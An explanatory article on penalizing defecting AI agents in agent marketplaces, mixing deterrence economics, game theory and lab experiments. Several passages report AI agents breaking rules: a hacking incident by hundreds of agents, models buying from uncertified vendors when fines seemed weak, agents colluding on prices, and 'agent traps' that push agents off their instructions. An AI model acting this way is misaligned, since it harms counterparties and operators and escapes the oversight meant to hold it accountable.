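# Automatic punishment of defecting agents in open AI agent marketplaces

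## What it means to punish a software agent

In markets where AI agents trade with each other, automatic punishment is a penalty that software or a standing procedure imposes on a party that breaks a deal or a rule, without a court hearing the case first. Designers of such markets propose it because the traders are often strangers, the sums are small, and the deals happen too fast for a person to review.

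Suppose a wholesaler's purchasing agent pays another firm's agent $60 to translate 5,000 product descriptions. Doing the job properly would cost the seller $40 in computing. The translated file comes back within a minute. The first few hundred entries are good, and the rest are filler that cost almost nothing to produce. The buyer's agent files a complaint. According to the seller's log, the input file arrived damaged, which would explain the filler if the log is genuine. Both agents' marketplace accounts are a week old.

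An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that acts and transacts for an owner without needing approval for each step. Its operator is the person or firm that runs it and bears its gains and losses. An open marketplace is one that any agent can join without a gatekeeper checking who operates it. Ordinary commerce is already partly like this. *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026), from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, describes a supplier that receives orders from a procurement agent and cannot tell whether the agent is legitimate, within its limits or impersonating a real buyer.

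Defection means taking the benefit of a deal without delivering one's own side, or breaking a market rule for gain. An agent that deliberately delivers filler defects in the first way, but one that delivers the same filler because a file was damaged does not defect. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) gives an example of the second way, in which a purchasing agent looking for the lowest price agrees with other buyers' agents on the most they will all pay suppliers. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, lists seven reasons why an agent might break rules or do damage, including faults in the underlying model, bad input data and hacking by other agents. Only one of the seven, a malicious request from the human user, is plainly defection by the operator.

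### Penalties and enforcers

A marketplace can require sellers to deposit a stake and confiscate some or all of it after a breach. This is called slashing in blockchain systems, and by extension the term also covers an automatic cut in a reputation score, which loses the operator future customers. A blocklist is a shared list of parties that its users refuse to deal with, so a single entry can shut an agent out of many businesses. Suspension closes the account temporarily or permanently. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), which adapts the sanctions that people use against cartels, proposes escalating all of these, with larger penalties and longer exclusions after repeated violations or when the evidence is stronger.

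The other party to the deal can punish the agent by leaving a bad rating or refusing further business. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a version in which each counterparty narrows the offender's standing in proportion to a verified breach and restores it after a remedy. A platform can suspend accounts that it hosts. A fixed program can apply a published rule to recorded events, as Ethereum's does to the validators who run that blockchain. A panel can also decide. In *TRUST* (2026), a design for decentralized AI services, human auditors vote on the work, and an auditor who disagrees with the consensus may lose money. These enforcers differ in their information and incentives. The buyer in the translation deal has seen what arrived but would like its $60 back. A fixed program has no stake in the outcome, but it can respond to the damaged file only if someone has entered the damage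 in its records.

### Whom a penalty reaches

A program has no money of its own, at least in law. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports an analysis by the firm Gamma Law that under current US law an AI wallet cannot own property or bear liability, so responsibility for its actions must fall on a user, a developer, a platform operator or some other recognized party. Confiscating an agent's stake therefore takes its operator's money, and the economics of law enforcement suggests that the operator is the right target. Polinsky and Shavell's *law, public enforcement of* (2008) explains that when a fine falls only on an agent who cannot pay it, the agent and the principal together escape part of the fine, which weakens deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell had employees and subcontractors in mind, but their reasoning also applies to software agents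 and their operators.

Punishing an agent is easier when its operator can be found. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over an incident in which about 700 of the company's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, observes that the state knew whom to sue because the agents had an owner, and asks what happens when an agent has copied itself to a rented server and controls its own wallet. Nobody has documented such an agent. A more ordinary problem in open marketplaces is that an agent has an operator whom no one can identify. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that penalizing one agent's ID then leaves its user free to create another, while penalizing the whole underlying model hits every innocent instance of it. Abandoning a punished identity and returning under a new one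 is known as whitewashing.

Some legal scholars want penalties that affect the agent itself as well as the humans responsible for it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that agents make countless decisions that no human reviews, so pressure on humans alone will fail to prevent some harms. They expect a capable agent to refrain from harm if the sanction would set back the goal it is pursuing. This works only if the sanction reaches the right agent, which is hard to ensure when agents copy themselves, merge and vanish. They propose a new kind of company, owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs, which would hold the money and computing power that its AIs need and so would have something to lose.

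Early evidence is odd on whether penalties enter an agent's planning in the way this argument needs. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models buy toner for a simulated company under a rule requiring certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Given only the command, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the experimenters added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%. Cheating made financial sense here, since it saved $2,400 for certain and risked a $2,400 fine at low odds, but it made at least as much sense when no one had mentioned a fine. Some models seem to have treated the weak penalty as a price for breaking the rule, as people have done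 with fines. Those models did not reliably minimize cost either. When the wording made certification optional but threatened a likely $7,200 fine, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified vendor only 18% of the time.

Punishment therefore works more reliably through the operator's losses. An operator that keeps losing stakes can retrain the agent, replace it or stop running it, regardless of how the agent interprets the rule.

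### When cheating stops paying

Let m be the profit on an honest deal and g the extra gain from cheating. Let p be the probability that the system penalizes a cheat, q the probability that it penalizes an honest party, and L everything the operator loses when a penalty falls, including future business. An honest participant treated as a defector is a false positive, so q is the false-positive rate. The operator's expected payoffs are

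- from honesty: m − qL
- from cheating: m + g − pL

Cheating does not pay when the first is larger than the second, which is to say when

g < (p − q)L.

*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) derives an equivalent condition for courts. Punishing the innocent weakens deterrence just as acquitting the guilty does, because people gain less from obeying the law if they might be punished anyway. Polinsky and Shavell credit this point to a 1986 paper by Png. Rizzolli and Stanca also ran a laboratory experiment in which participants chose whether to steal from one another under varying error rates. Both kinds of error increased stealing, and wrongful punishment increased it more. Risk aversion predicts this difference, which disappeared once the experimenters held the expected utility gain from stealing constant.

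Raising L can deter cheating even when the detector is poor, but it also increases what honest sellers lose to wrongful penalties. In the translation deal, m is $20 and g is $40. If p is 95% and q is 2%, any L above about $43 deters cheating, and at that level an honest seller expects to lose 86 cents a deal to error. If the detector instead catches half the cheats and penalizes 45% of honest sellers, L must exceed $800 to deter cheating. An honest seller would then expect to lose $360 on a deal that earns $20, and would leave the market.

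More generally, L must be above g/(p − q) to deter cheating and below m/q to keep honest sellers in the market. Both are possible only when q/p is less than m/(m + g), which is one third for this deal. That condition doesn't depend on L, so no penalty can make up for a detector that fails it. If q equals p, penalties of any size deter nobody, and if q exceeds p, they favor cheaters. L is also limited in practice, because an operator who can open a new account for free loses only the stake and the value of the old account's reputation.

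Stakes cost honest sellers money even when the detector makes no mistakes. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a stake that grows with the volume of business a seller handles, and the money it ties up lowers the return on honest work in every period. A marketplace could reduce this loss by paying a return on the stake.

The role of q is disputed. The condition assumes that a cheat no longer runs the honest party's risk of a wrongful penalty. Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objected that this is false where the error concerns who did it, because a person who commits one crime can still be convicted of someone else's. For such errors q largely cancels out and the condition moves toward g < pL. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, defended the older view. Agent markets will produce both mistakes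 about the act, such as reading a damaged file as deliberate filler, and mistakes about identity, such as blaming the wrong agent in a chain of five subcontractors. Mistakes about identity may matter less, for Lando's reason, but the wrongly blamed agent still bears the penalty, and p falls if the real culprit goes free as a result.

### How many of the punished are guilty

A detector can satisfy the deterrence condition by a wide margin and still punish mostly honest agents. If 1% of 10,000 agents defect, a system that catches 95% of defectors and wrongly flags 2% of honest agents will penalize 95 of the 100 defectors and 198 of the 9,900 honest agents. About two in three penalties are wrongful, even though the difference between the two rates, p − q, is 93 percentage points.

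This is the base-rate problem, familiar from computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for a detector of break-ins. Better detection would hardly help here, because even catching all 100 defectors would leave the 198 wrongful penalties in place. To make even half the penalties correct, the system would need a false-positive rate below 1%. Successful deterrence increases the share of penalties that are wrongful. If defection falls to one agent in a thousand, the same system penalizes 9 or 10 defectors and about 200 honest agents.

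The speed at which agents trade makes this problem worse. If the 2% error rate applies to each deal and the errors are independent, an honest agent that completes 100 deals has an 87% chance of at least one wrongful penalty, and a busy agent could complete that many in an afternoon.

### Fast enforcement or prevention

Advocates of automatic enforcement also begin with the speed of agents. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms are thought to have set off a sudden market collapse. They propose three tiers of oversight. AI overseers watch the market in real time, enforce basic rules and flag anomalies. Automated adjudicators take the flagged cases and can place temporary holds on accounts or transactions while they gather evidence. Human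 experts handle the remaining cases, which are complex, novel or high-stakes. All three tiers depend on tamper-proof records and standardized audit trails.

Reputation in this scheme is a collection of signed credentials that a later buyer can verify, such as a marketplace's attestation that a seller completed a transaction. Regulators could revoke credentials and expel rule-breakers from the network. Other advocates would do without a central authority and leave enforcement to code that anyone can read, so that every participant knows the penalty before trading. *Virtual Agent Economies* agrees only in part, supporting identifiers that no central body controls but also regulators with real powers. It also recommends disposable identifiers for agents on temporary tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scheme because revoking a disposable identity's credentials does little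 to penalize its operator. For some purposes, the paper would require proof that a unique human is behind an account.

A temporary hold incapacitates an agent, meaning that it removes the agent from a position where it can do harm. The deterrence condition leaves out this benefit, which Polinsky and Shavell treat as an aim separate from deterrence. Freezing an agent with a faulty model stops the damage even though no incentive would have changed its conduct.

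Sceptics would rather prevent the breach. The simplest method is escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the payment until the buyer accepts the work. With escrow, the wholesaler in the translation deal would still have a claim on its $60. *AgentValve* (2026) limits how much a buyer can lose before the buyer pays. It objects that a good reputation score, including one in a public registry such as ERC-8004, does not limit the sum at risk. Mediation during a deal is another way to prevent breaches. Good records help with both punishment and prevention, but only to a degree. Google's Agent Payments Protocol can show what information each participant had when a transaction ends in dispute, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that this does not help when an agent buys something its owner did not approve.

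Prevention takes time and money on every deal, including the great majority that would have gone well without it. Whether penalties are the better choice depends largely on three dangers.

A false-positive cascade is a chain in which a wrongful penalty causes failures that draw further penalties. If a marketplace suspends an honest translation agent with forty open jobs, forty buyers receive nothing. Buyers that resell the work then miss their own deadlines, and a program that checks only for missed deadlines penalizes them too. A wrongful penalty can also lead to more penalties for the same account by lowering its score. In *TRUST*, a vote against the consensus lowers an auditor's reputation, and a lower reputation makes it more likely that the auditor loses money on the next such vote.

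When the trading parties punish each other directly, they risk a retaliation spiral, in which each penalty prompts another in return. Suppose a wholesaler's agent lowers a translator's rating because the translation contained filler. The translator's agent, which has a damaged file in its log, classifies the penalty as malicious and lowers the wholesaler's rating. The two programs can repeat this many times before either operator checks on them.

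The third danger is manipulation of the enforcer. A cheat can file false complaints against a rival, or pack a voting panel, using Sybil identities, which are accounts that one party controls but presents as independent. Tomašev and colleagues also warn of "agent traps", inputs crafted to make an agent depart from its instructions. A rival could use one to make an honest agent break a rule where the overseer will see it. Polinsky and Shavell analyze the human equivalent, in which police officers frame innocent people, and find that it dilutes deterrence in the same way as a mistaken conviction. Framing raises q, and a larger L makes each false accusation more damaging to the accused rival.

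## Repeated dealings in which cooperation is sometimes misread

Two honest agents that deal with each other repeatedly can fall into a cycle of retaliation after a single mistake. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, no matter what the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both cheat.

Suppose two firms' agents exchange translations every day. Careful work costs the sender's firm $1 in computing and is worth $3 to the other firm. If both agents do careful work, each firm gains $2 a day, and if both send filler, neither gains anything. If only one sends filler, its firm gains $3 and the other loses $1. On any single day, filler is the better choice because it saves $1 whatever the other agent sends. Over many days, filler may be the worse choice because the other agent can respond to it.

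In the noisy version of the game, each move has a small probability of turning into its opposite, as when a damaged file turns careful work into filler. Each player sees the other's actual move but not the intended one.

### Tit for tat after one error

Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both agents play it and agent A's file is damaged on day 2, the exchange goes as follows.

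| Day | A sends | B sends | A's firm gains | B's firm gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | careful work | careful work | $2 | $2 |
| 2 | filler, by mistake | careful work | $3 | −$1 |
| 3 | careful work | filler | −$1 | $3 |
| 4 | filler | careful work | $3 | −$1 |
| 5 | careful work | filler | −$1 | $3 |

B retaliates for A's mistake on day 3, A retaliates in turn on day 4, and so on. Each firm now averages $1 a day, half of what it earned before. The same happens if A's file was fine but B's checking software misread it.

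Only another mistake ends the alternation. If the agent due to send filler sends careful work by accident, both return to full cooperation. If the agent due to send careful work sends filler by accident, both settle into sending filler every day. These two outcomes are equally likely, and from either one the next mistake starts the alternation again. So in the long run the pair spends half its days alternating, a quarter in full cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection, and each agent cooperates half the time.

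Those proportions don't depend on the error rate. If each agent errs on 1% of days, the pair stays in each pattern for about 50 days, and at 0.1% for about 500. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, likewise found that tit for tat's performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low noise. This is a long-run result, and a pair that deals only 20 times at an error rate of 0.1% will probably never see a mistake. The model also rests on the optimistic assumption that errors run both ways. Files get damaged by accident, but filler rarely turns into a good translation by accident. If mistakes only make things worse, two tit-for-tat players end up in mutual defection and stay there.

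### Permanent punishment

Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects and then defects forever. Without noise, it is a very effective threat, and it does no harm because nobody ever has to carry it out. With noise, a single error can trigger permanent punishment. If each of two players errs 1% of the time, a round has about a 98% chance (0.99 × 0.99) of passing without an error, so permanent punishment starts after about 50 rounds on average. The chance that the pair is still cooperating after 200 rounds is below 2%. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) points out that the strategy has no way to restore cooperation.

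When cooperation is sometimes misread, grim trigger does more harm the longer the relationship lasts. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compared grim trigger with limited retaliation in simulations where players could revise their moves at random moments and sometimes made mistakes. As games got longer, payoffs fell sharply under grim trigger but stayed fairly stable under limited retaliation. The gap between the two strategies' payoffs also widened as mistakes became more frequent.

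### How much forgiveness is safe

Molander's remedy was generous tit for tat, a strategy that always cooperates after the other player cooperates and cooperates with some probability f after the other player defects. If f is too large, the other player does better by defecting.

Against this strategy, each of an agent's moves affects only the partner's next move. Sending filler today saves $1. It also lowers the chance of receiving careful work tomorrow from 1 to f, which costs 3(1 − f) dollars on average. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

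1 < 3(1 − f), or f < 2/3.

For any benefit b and cost c, the limit on f is 1 − c/b. This is the deterrence condition again, with the saved cost as the gain from cheating and the partner's withheld work as the penalty. An agent that always sends filler earns 3f dollars a day. At f = 2/3 that equals the $2 an honest agent earns, so a designer would set f slightly lower. At f = 0.8 the cheating agent earns $2.40 a day while its partner loses 80 cents, and more agents will start cheating.

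Below the limit, more forgiveness is better for two honest players because it shortens the chain of retaliation after each mistake. With f at two thirds, a single error leads to half an extra defection on average, and a pair with a 1% error rate cooperates 98.5% of the time. But forgiving only one defection in ten achieves most of the gain, raising cooperation from 50% to about 92%. A designer who fears exploitation can therefore choose a rate far below the limit and still avoid most of the damage from mistakes.

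The limit also assumes that the relationship continues indefinitely. If the chance of another deal after each one is only a half, the threat of withholding work is half as strong, and the limit falls from two thirds to one third. If the chance is one in three or less, even tit for tat with no forgiveness fails to deter defection.

*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) describes a 1992 experiment in which Nowak and Sigmund tested forgiveness in a population. They took 99 randomly chosen strategies, each of which responded only to the opponent's last move, and added one that was almost tit for tat. Strategies with higher payoffs became more common. At first, the strategy closest to constant defection seemed about to eliminate the others. Much later, the near-copy of tit for tat also declined, and generous tit for tat replaced all the others. With the payoffs used, it forgave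 about a third of defections.

In *Reactive Strategies*, Júnior, da Silva and Wardil (2014) found that generous tit for tat wins only if the number of available strategies is not too large, and that defection wins otherwise. In the simulations in Nowak's *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), cooperation typically ended when reciprocating players drifted into being too lenient, which let defectors in. Populations of 1,000 with a steady supply of new strategies stayed diverse enough to slow this drift, and they cooperated nearly all the time. Populations of 100 mostly failed to cooperate when cooperators gave up almost as much as their partners gained.

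### Punishing when nobody has cheated

In the translation exchange, each agent can see what the other sent. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a harder case, a cartel whose members have agreed to restrict output and keep prices high. Members cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which drops when somebody overproduces but also when demand is weak. Cooperation here means price fixing, which most readers will not want to protect, but the reasoning applies to any agreement that the parties monitor through a noisy signal.

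The firms in the model agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all produce at the ordinary competitive level for a fixed number of periods, in effect a price war, and then restrict output again. A firm that overproduces gains at once but makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds if the added risk just offsets the gain from producing a little more.

If the firms get this balance right, none of them ever cheats, so weak demand causes every price war, and every firm knows it. They must fight these price wars anyway, because if they excused low prices on the ground that nobody had cheated, overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would start doing it.

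Ellison illustrates this with a two-firm version in *Dynamic Competition*, a set of MIT lecture slides. Each firm sets a price, and the cheaper one gets all the customers. In a bad period there are no customers. A firm with no sales can't tell whether the period was bad or its rival undercut it. If one firm trusted its rival enough to keep its price high even after a million periods without a sale, the rival would undercut it in every one of them.

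So no arrangement deters cheating in this model without sometimes punishing the innocent, and what remains to choose is how long the punishment lasts. Let α be the probability of a bad period and δ the value that a firm puts on a dollar of next period's profit compared with a dollar now. Ellison shows that a price war of T periods deters undercutting if

2(1 − α)δ − (1 − 2α)δᵀ⁺¹ ≥ 1.

A longer price war makes the second term smaller, so the condition is easier to meet, but it also destroys more profit each time a bad period sets it off. The firms therefore do best with the shortest war that satisfies the condition. With δ at 0.95 and bad periods 10% of the time, two periods are enough, and the firms keep about 84% of the profit they would make if nobody ever cheated or punished. If 40% of periods are bad, the war must last six periods and they keep a third. At 45% it must last fifteen and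 they keep 18%. Above about 47%, not even a permanent war works, because bad periods would end the cooperation so soon anyway that a firm has too little future profit to lose by undercutting.

Green and Porter thought American railways in the 1880s came close to their model. They give an example, using numbers near those Porter had estimated for rail freight, in which a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. The industry in this example spends about a fifth of its time in punishment, even though no firm ever cheats.

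One way to reduce this waste is to ask for less cooperation. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, calculated that when firms choose the trigger price and the length of punishment well, they generally produce more than would maximize their joint profit in a single period. They give up some profit in normal times, but cheating becomes less tempting and they can punish less. They should allow more output when demand is noisier.

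The other way is to transfer value instead of destroying it. A price war hurts every firm because firms cannot tell from the price who overproduced. Ellison cites work by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) showing that in many settings where the evidence points to a particular firm, the others can gain what it loses by taking some of its market share. A marketplace does something similar when it gives a confiscated stake to the disappointed buyer. The money is not wasted, but buyers then have a reason to complain about good work. The cartel model leaves out this problem because all its firms see the same price.

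### How people play

In theory, then, players should tolerate some bad outcomes and end their punishments. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested whether people do. They had 384 volunteers at Harvard play the repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. After each round a game continued with probability 7/8, so games averaged about eight rounds, and no one had the same partner in two games. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each player's choice with probability 1/8. Players knew this rate and learned when their own choice had been reversed, but they could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. Control treatments used error rates of 1/16 and zero. The benefit of cooperation was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times its cost.

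When the benefit of cooperation was only 1.5 times the cost, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and players cooperated in 32% of rounds. At higher benefit-to-cost ratios, they cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds. With a ratio of 4, an error rate of 1/16 did not visibly reduce cooperation, which was 82% compared with 78% without errors. At an error rate of 1/8, cooperation dropped to 59%.

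Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leniency, not retaliating for a first defection, from forgiveness, returning to cooperation after having punished. Noise increased both. With a ratio of 4, players let a first defection pass 42% of the time when there were no errors, 77% at an error rate of 1/16, and 66% at 1/8. Forgiveness rose from 19% without errors to 47% at 1/16 and 32% at 1/8. Surprisingly, both were higher at 1/16 than at 1/8, and Fudenberg and colleagues do not explain why. Many players said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt because the first defection was probably an error.

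The researchers then estimated which strategies the players had used and simulated what each would earn against the whole mix. The table gives some results for an error rate of 1/8.

| Strategy | Share of players, ratio 4 | Points per game, ratio 4 | Points per game, ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for two tats (defect only after two defections in a row) | 20% | 29.67 | 1.53 |
| Tit for tat | 7% | 29.01 | 2.40 |
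| Always cooperate | 6% | 28.13 | −1.25 |
| Grim trigger | 4% | 23.99 | 3.02 |
| Always defect | 23% | 21.04 | 3.73 |
| Defect once, then tit for two tats | none found | 29.73 | 1.93 |

Among the strategies people used, the lenient ones earned the most when cooperation was worth a lot, and grim trigger did badly. The order nearly reversed when cooperation was worth little. The right amount of leniency therefore depends on what a continued relationship is worth. The formula for f suggests the same, although people were lenient mostly by waiting for a second or third defection rather than by forgiving at random.

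An agent can exploit a fixed allowance of this kind by alternating between filler and careful work. It never defects twice in a row, so tit for two tats never punishes it unless an error intervenes. In the translation exchange, the alternating agent would average $2.50 a day and its partner 50 cents. Random forgiveness doesn't have this weakness, because every defection carries the same risk of a response. Almost nobody in the experiment exploited the lenient players, and doing so would have gained little in that mixed population. In the table, the exploitive strategy beats tit for two tats by 0.2%. Software agents may exploit leniency more than students did in a 90-minute session, since an operator can test thousands of variations against a published rule before trading.

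At a ratio of 4, nearly a quarter of players also seem to have defected constantly, although this earned 29% less than tit for two tats. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that people who expect defection and almost never try cooperating do not learn that they are wrong. The open-science group FORRT lists one replication of the main finding, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful.

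### Agents that meet once

All these results concern a fixed set of players who meet again. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky note in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* that the theory of repeated games began with this case. In an open marketplace, a buyer's agent may never meet the same seller twice. The chance of another deal is then close to zero, and by the calculation above, neither tit for tat nor any forgiving version of it can deter a cheat. The penalty has to come from somebody else, through a stake or a record that later buyers consult.

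Third parties lack the built-in incentive to punish that a cheated partner has. An agent that answers filler with filler saves $1 and stops working for a cheat. A third party that makes the effort to report or punish a seller gets neither benefit, and punishing may even cost it money.

Leniency is also harder to offer to strangers. Tit for two tats works because the partner remembers the first defection. Buyers who each excuse a first offence will excuse the same seller indefinitely unless they share a record. Even with a shared record, a seller that can open new accounts for free gets one unpunished defection per account. A marketplace can safely excuse first offences only if a new identity costs more than a seller gains from cheating once.

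The same arithmetic of errors applies to marketplaces. A marketplace that expels sellers at their first bad delivery plays grim trigger on behalf of all its buyers. If 1% of honest deliveries look bad, an honest seller lasts 100 deals on average and then loses every customer instead of one. A temporary suspension avoids this, and by Green and Porter's reasoning it should last just long enough to make cheating unprofitable. That length depends on how much business the seller loses while suspended. For an agent that completes thousands of deals a day, a suspension of a few hours may be as heavy a penalty as a ten-week price war was for a railway.

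## Laboratory groups whose members can fine one another

People often pay to punish a cheat even when they gain nothing from it. Most of the evidence comes from the public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much money to put into a shared project. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each member earns most by contributing nothing. In the version with punishment, members then see each other's contributions and can pay to reduce one another's income, with nobody receiving the money taken away.

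### One round of the game

The standard parameters come from *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000). Each of four members receives 20 tokens, which they can keep or contribute to a group project. Every token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to each member, so the contributor gives up 1 token and gets 0.4 back, while the group gets 1.6 in total. Each member earns 32 tokens if everyone contributes all 20, and 20 tokens if nobody contributes.

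Members can then fine each other by assigning points. Each point takes away 10% of what the target earned in the first stage. The first two points against the same person cost 1 token each, and further points cost more. The maximum of ten points costs 30 tokens in total. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla contribute everything and each assign two points to Dan, who contributes nothing. Dan loses 60% of his first-stage earnings, and the other three pay 2 tokens each.

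| Member | Contributes | Earns before fines | Pays to fine Dan | Loses to fines | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 24 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Ben | 20 | 24 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Carla | 20 | 24 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Dan | 0 | 44 | 0 | 26.4 | 17.6 |

Dan would have earned 32 tokens by contributing, so free riding has cost him 14.4. But the fines also cut the group's total from 116 tokens to 83.6, barely more than the 80 it would have had if nobody had contributed. They are worth their cost only if they change what people do in other rounds.

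Three points would have been enough to make free riding unprofitable, because they cut Dan's income to 30.8 tokens. Ann, Ben and Carla could share the cost at 1 token each, but each of them saves that token by leaving the fining to the other two. If one of them drops out, Dan keeps 35.2 tokens and free riding is profitable again. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which everyone gains from enforcement but each prefers that others pay for it. If all four cared only about tokens and knew this about each other, nobody would pay for a fine or contribute.

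### What people did

Fehr and Gächter had 112 students in Zurich play ten rounds with fines and ten without. In some sessions the groups stayed together, and in others the computer formed new groups every round. Even in the fixed groups, members could not tell who had contributed what in earlier rounds, so nobody could build a reputation. The table gives average contributions out of 20.

| | All rounds, no fines | All rounds, fines | Last round, no fines | Last round, fines |
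|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Members mainly fined people who contributed less than the rest of their group, and the fines grew with the shortfall. In fixed groups, a member who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 penalty points, which took away about two thirds of that member's income for the round. After a fine, members of fixed groups who had kept some of their tokens contributed more in the next round 89% of the time, and the average increase was 4.6 tokens.

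In the changing groups the figures were 78% and 3.8 tokens. An extra contribution of 3.8 tokens gives each of the contributor's next three partners about 1.5 tokens. Participants paid to fine others even though they would usually not be among those partners. Behavior was not significantly different in sessions that Fehr and Gächter ran so that no two participants ever met twice.

Fines lowered average earnings at first. In fixed groups, average earnings with fines overtook those without in the fourth round and were about 20% higher in the last. In changing groups, they were higher only in the last two rounds, and by 10% in the final one. In a marketplace where new agents keep arriving, fines might never start to raise earnings, because each newcomer has to learn that defectors really are fined.

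### Striking back

Participants in Zurich learned how many points they had received but not who had assigned them, so they could not tell whom to fine in return. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) studied what happens when people who have been fined can fine back. Cooperators became less willing to fine free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did with no fines. About a quarter of all fines led to a fine in return.

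An earlier version of the study, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), gives figures for groups that changed every round. Participants imposed 136 of a possible 1,080 fines. Of the counter-fines, 55% matched the original fine and 13% exceeded it. In two of three sessions, average contributions were higher with fines and counter-fines than without any (6.8 tokens against 4.0, and 5.8 against 3.2). In the third, where four people never contributed, they were lower (2.5 against 3.6). The paper gives the overall average with counter-fines as 3.77 tokens, but the three sessions were the same size and the mean of their averages is about 5.0. Either figure is less than half the average of 10.4 tokens in a control session with fines but no counter-fines. That comparison is rough because the control session had only 12 participants, who were also more generous without fines.

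The risk of retaliation may explain why people held back from fining others. Assigning one point costs a member 1 token. If a quarter of fines draw an equal fine in return, and each returned fine takes 10% of a 24-token income, the expected cost rises to 1.6 tokens. Retaliation makes the second-order free-rider problem worse, because the member who enforces the rule pays for the fine and also risks being fined.

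A dispute ends quickly when participants have only one chance to retaliate. Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011), in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, let disputes continue for as long as participants kept fining each other, with few restrictions on who could fine whom. Participants saw the danger of a feud and adopted strategies that prevented one. Rockenbach and Wolff (2019) studied groups in which each round's final balance became the next round's budget, so a fine also reduced what its target could contribute later. Groups whose cooperators fined free riders straight away fell into cycles of retaliation, while groups that waited before fining became richer. An agent that loses its stake is in a similar position to a fined participant if it needs the stake to take on more work.

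Feuds are also more likely when people disagree about the rule. *Normative conflicts and feuds*, by Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening, studied groups whose members received different returns from the project, so that equal contributions and equal earnings were both plausible standards of fairness. Fines were much more likely to start a feud in these groups. Someone who contributes the fair amount under one standard can look like a free rider under the other, and will regard the fine as an attack. The buyer's agent and the seller's agent in the translation deal similarly disagree about who should bear the loss from a damaged file.

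Andrighetto and colleagues (2016) found that contributions and earnings were higher whenever group members could communicate. Members kept the same identifying number throughout, so everyone could follow everyone else's record, and the study did not find that counter-fines lowered cooperation.

### Fining the people who cooperate

Some people fine members who contributed more than they did, which economists call antisocial punishment. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. The groups ranged from those that fined only low contributors to those that fined high contributors just as much. In some places, antisocial punishment cancelled the effect of fines on cooperation. It was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Sixteen places are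 too few to separate the effects of these two factors from other differences between countries, but they do show that the Zurich result can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

Fehr and Gächter gave their participants a questionnaire and found several possible reasons for fining cooperators. Some free riders expected cooperators to fine them, so they fined first. Others may have been taking revenge on whoever seemed likely to have fined them in the previous round, and some wanted to earn more than the rest of the group. Participants taking revenge could easily fine the wrong person, because nobody knew who had fined them.

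Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) tested the first explanation by giving groups many possible stages of punishment instead of one. They found no antisocial punishment in the first stage, and concluded that in the usual experiment it is mostly retaliation in advance. A free rider who won't be able to respond to a fine has to retaliate before being fined. If so, letting members respond to fines prevents this abuse but also allows feuds.

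### False reports

In all these experiments, group members saw accurate reports of each other's contributions. Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, gave each contributor a 10% chance of appearing to the group as a free rider. When reports were accurate, heavier fines always raised earnings net of punishment costs. With false reports, fines of ordinary strength left groups significantly worse off than no fines, even in the long run. Severe fines increased cooperation, but their cost offset the gain, so groups earned roughly as much as they would have without fines.

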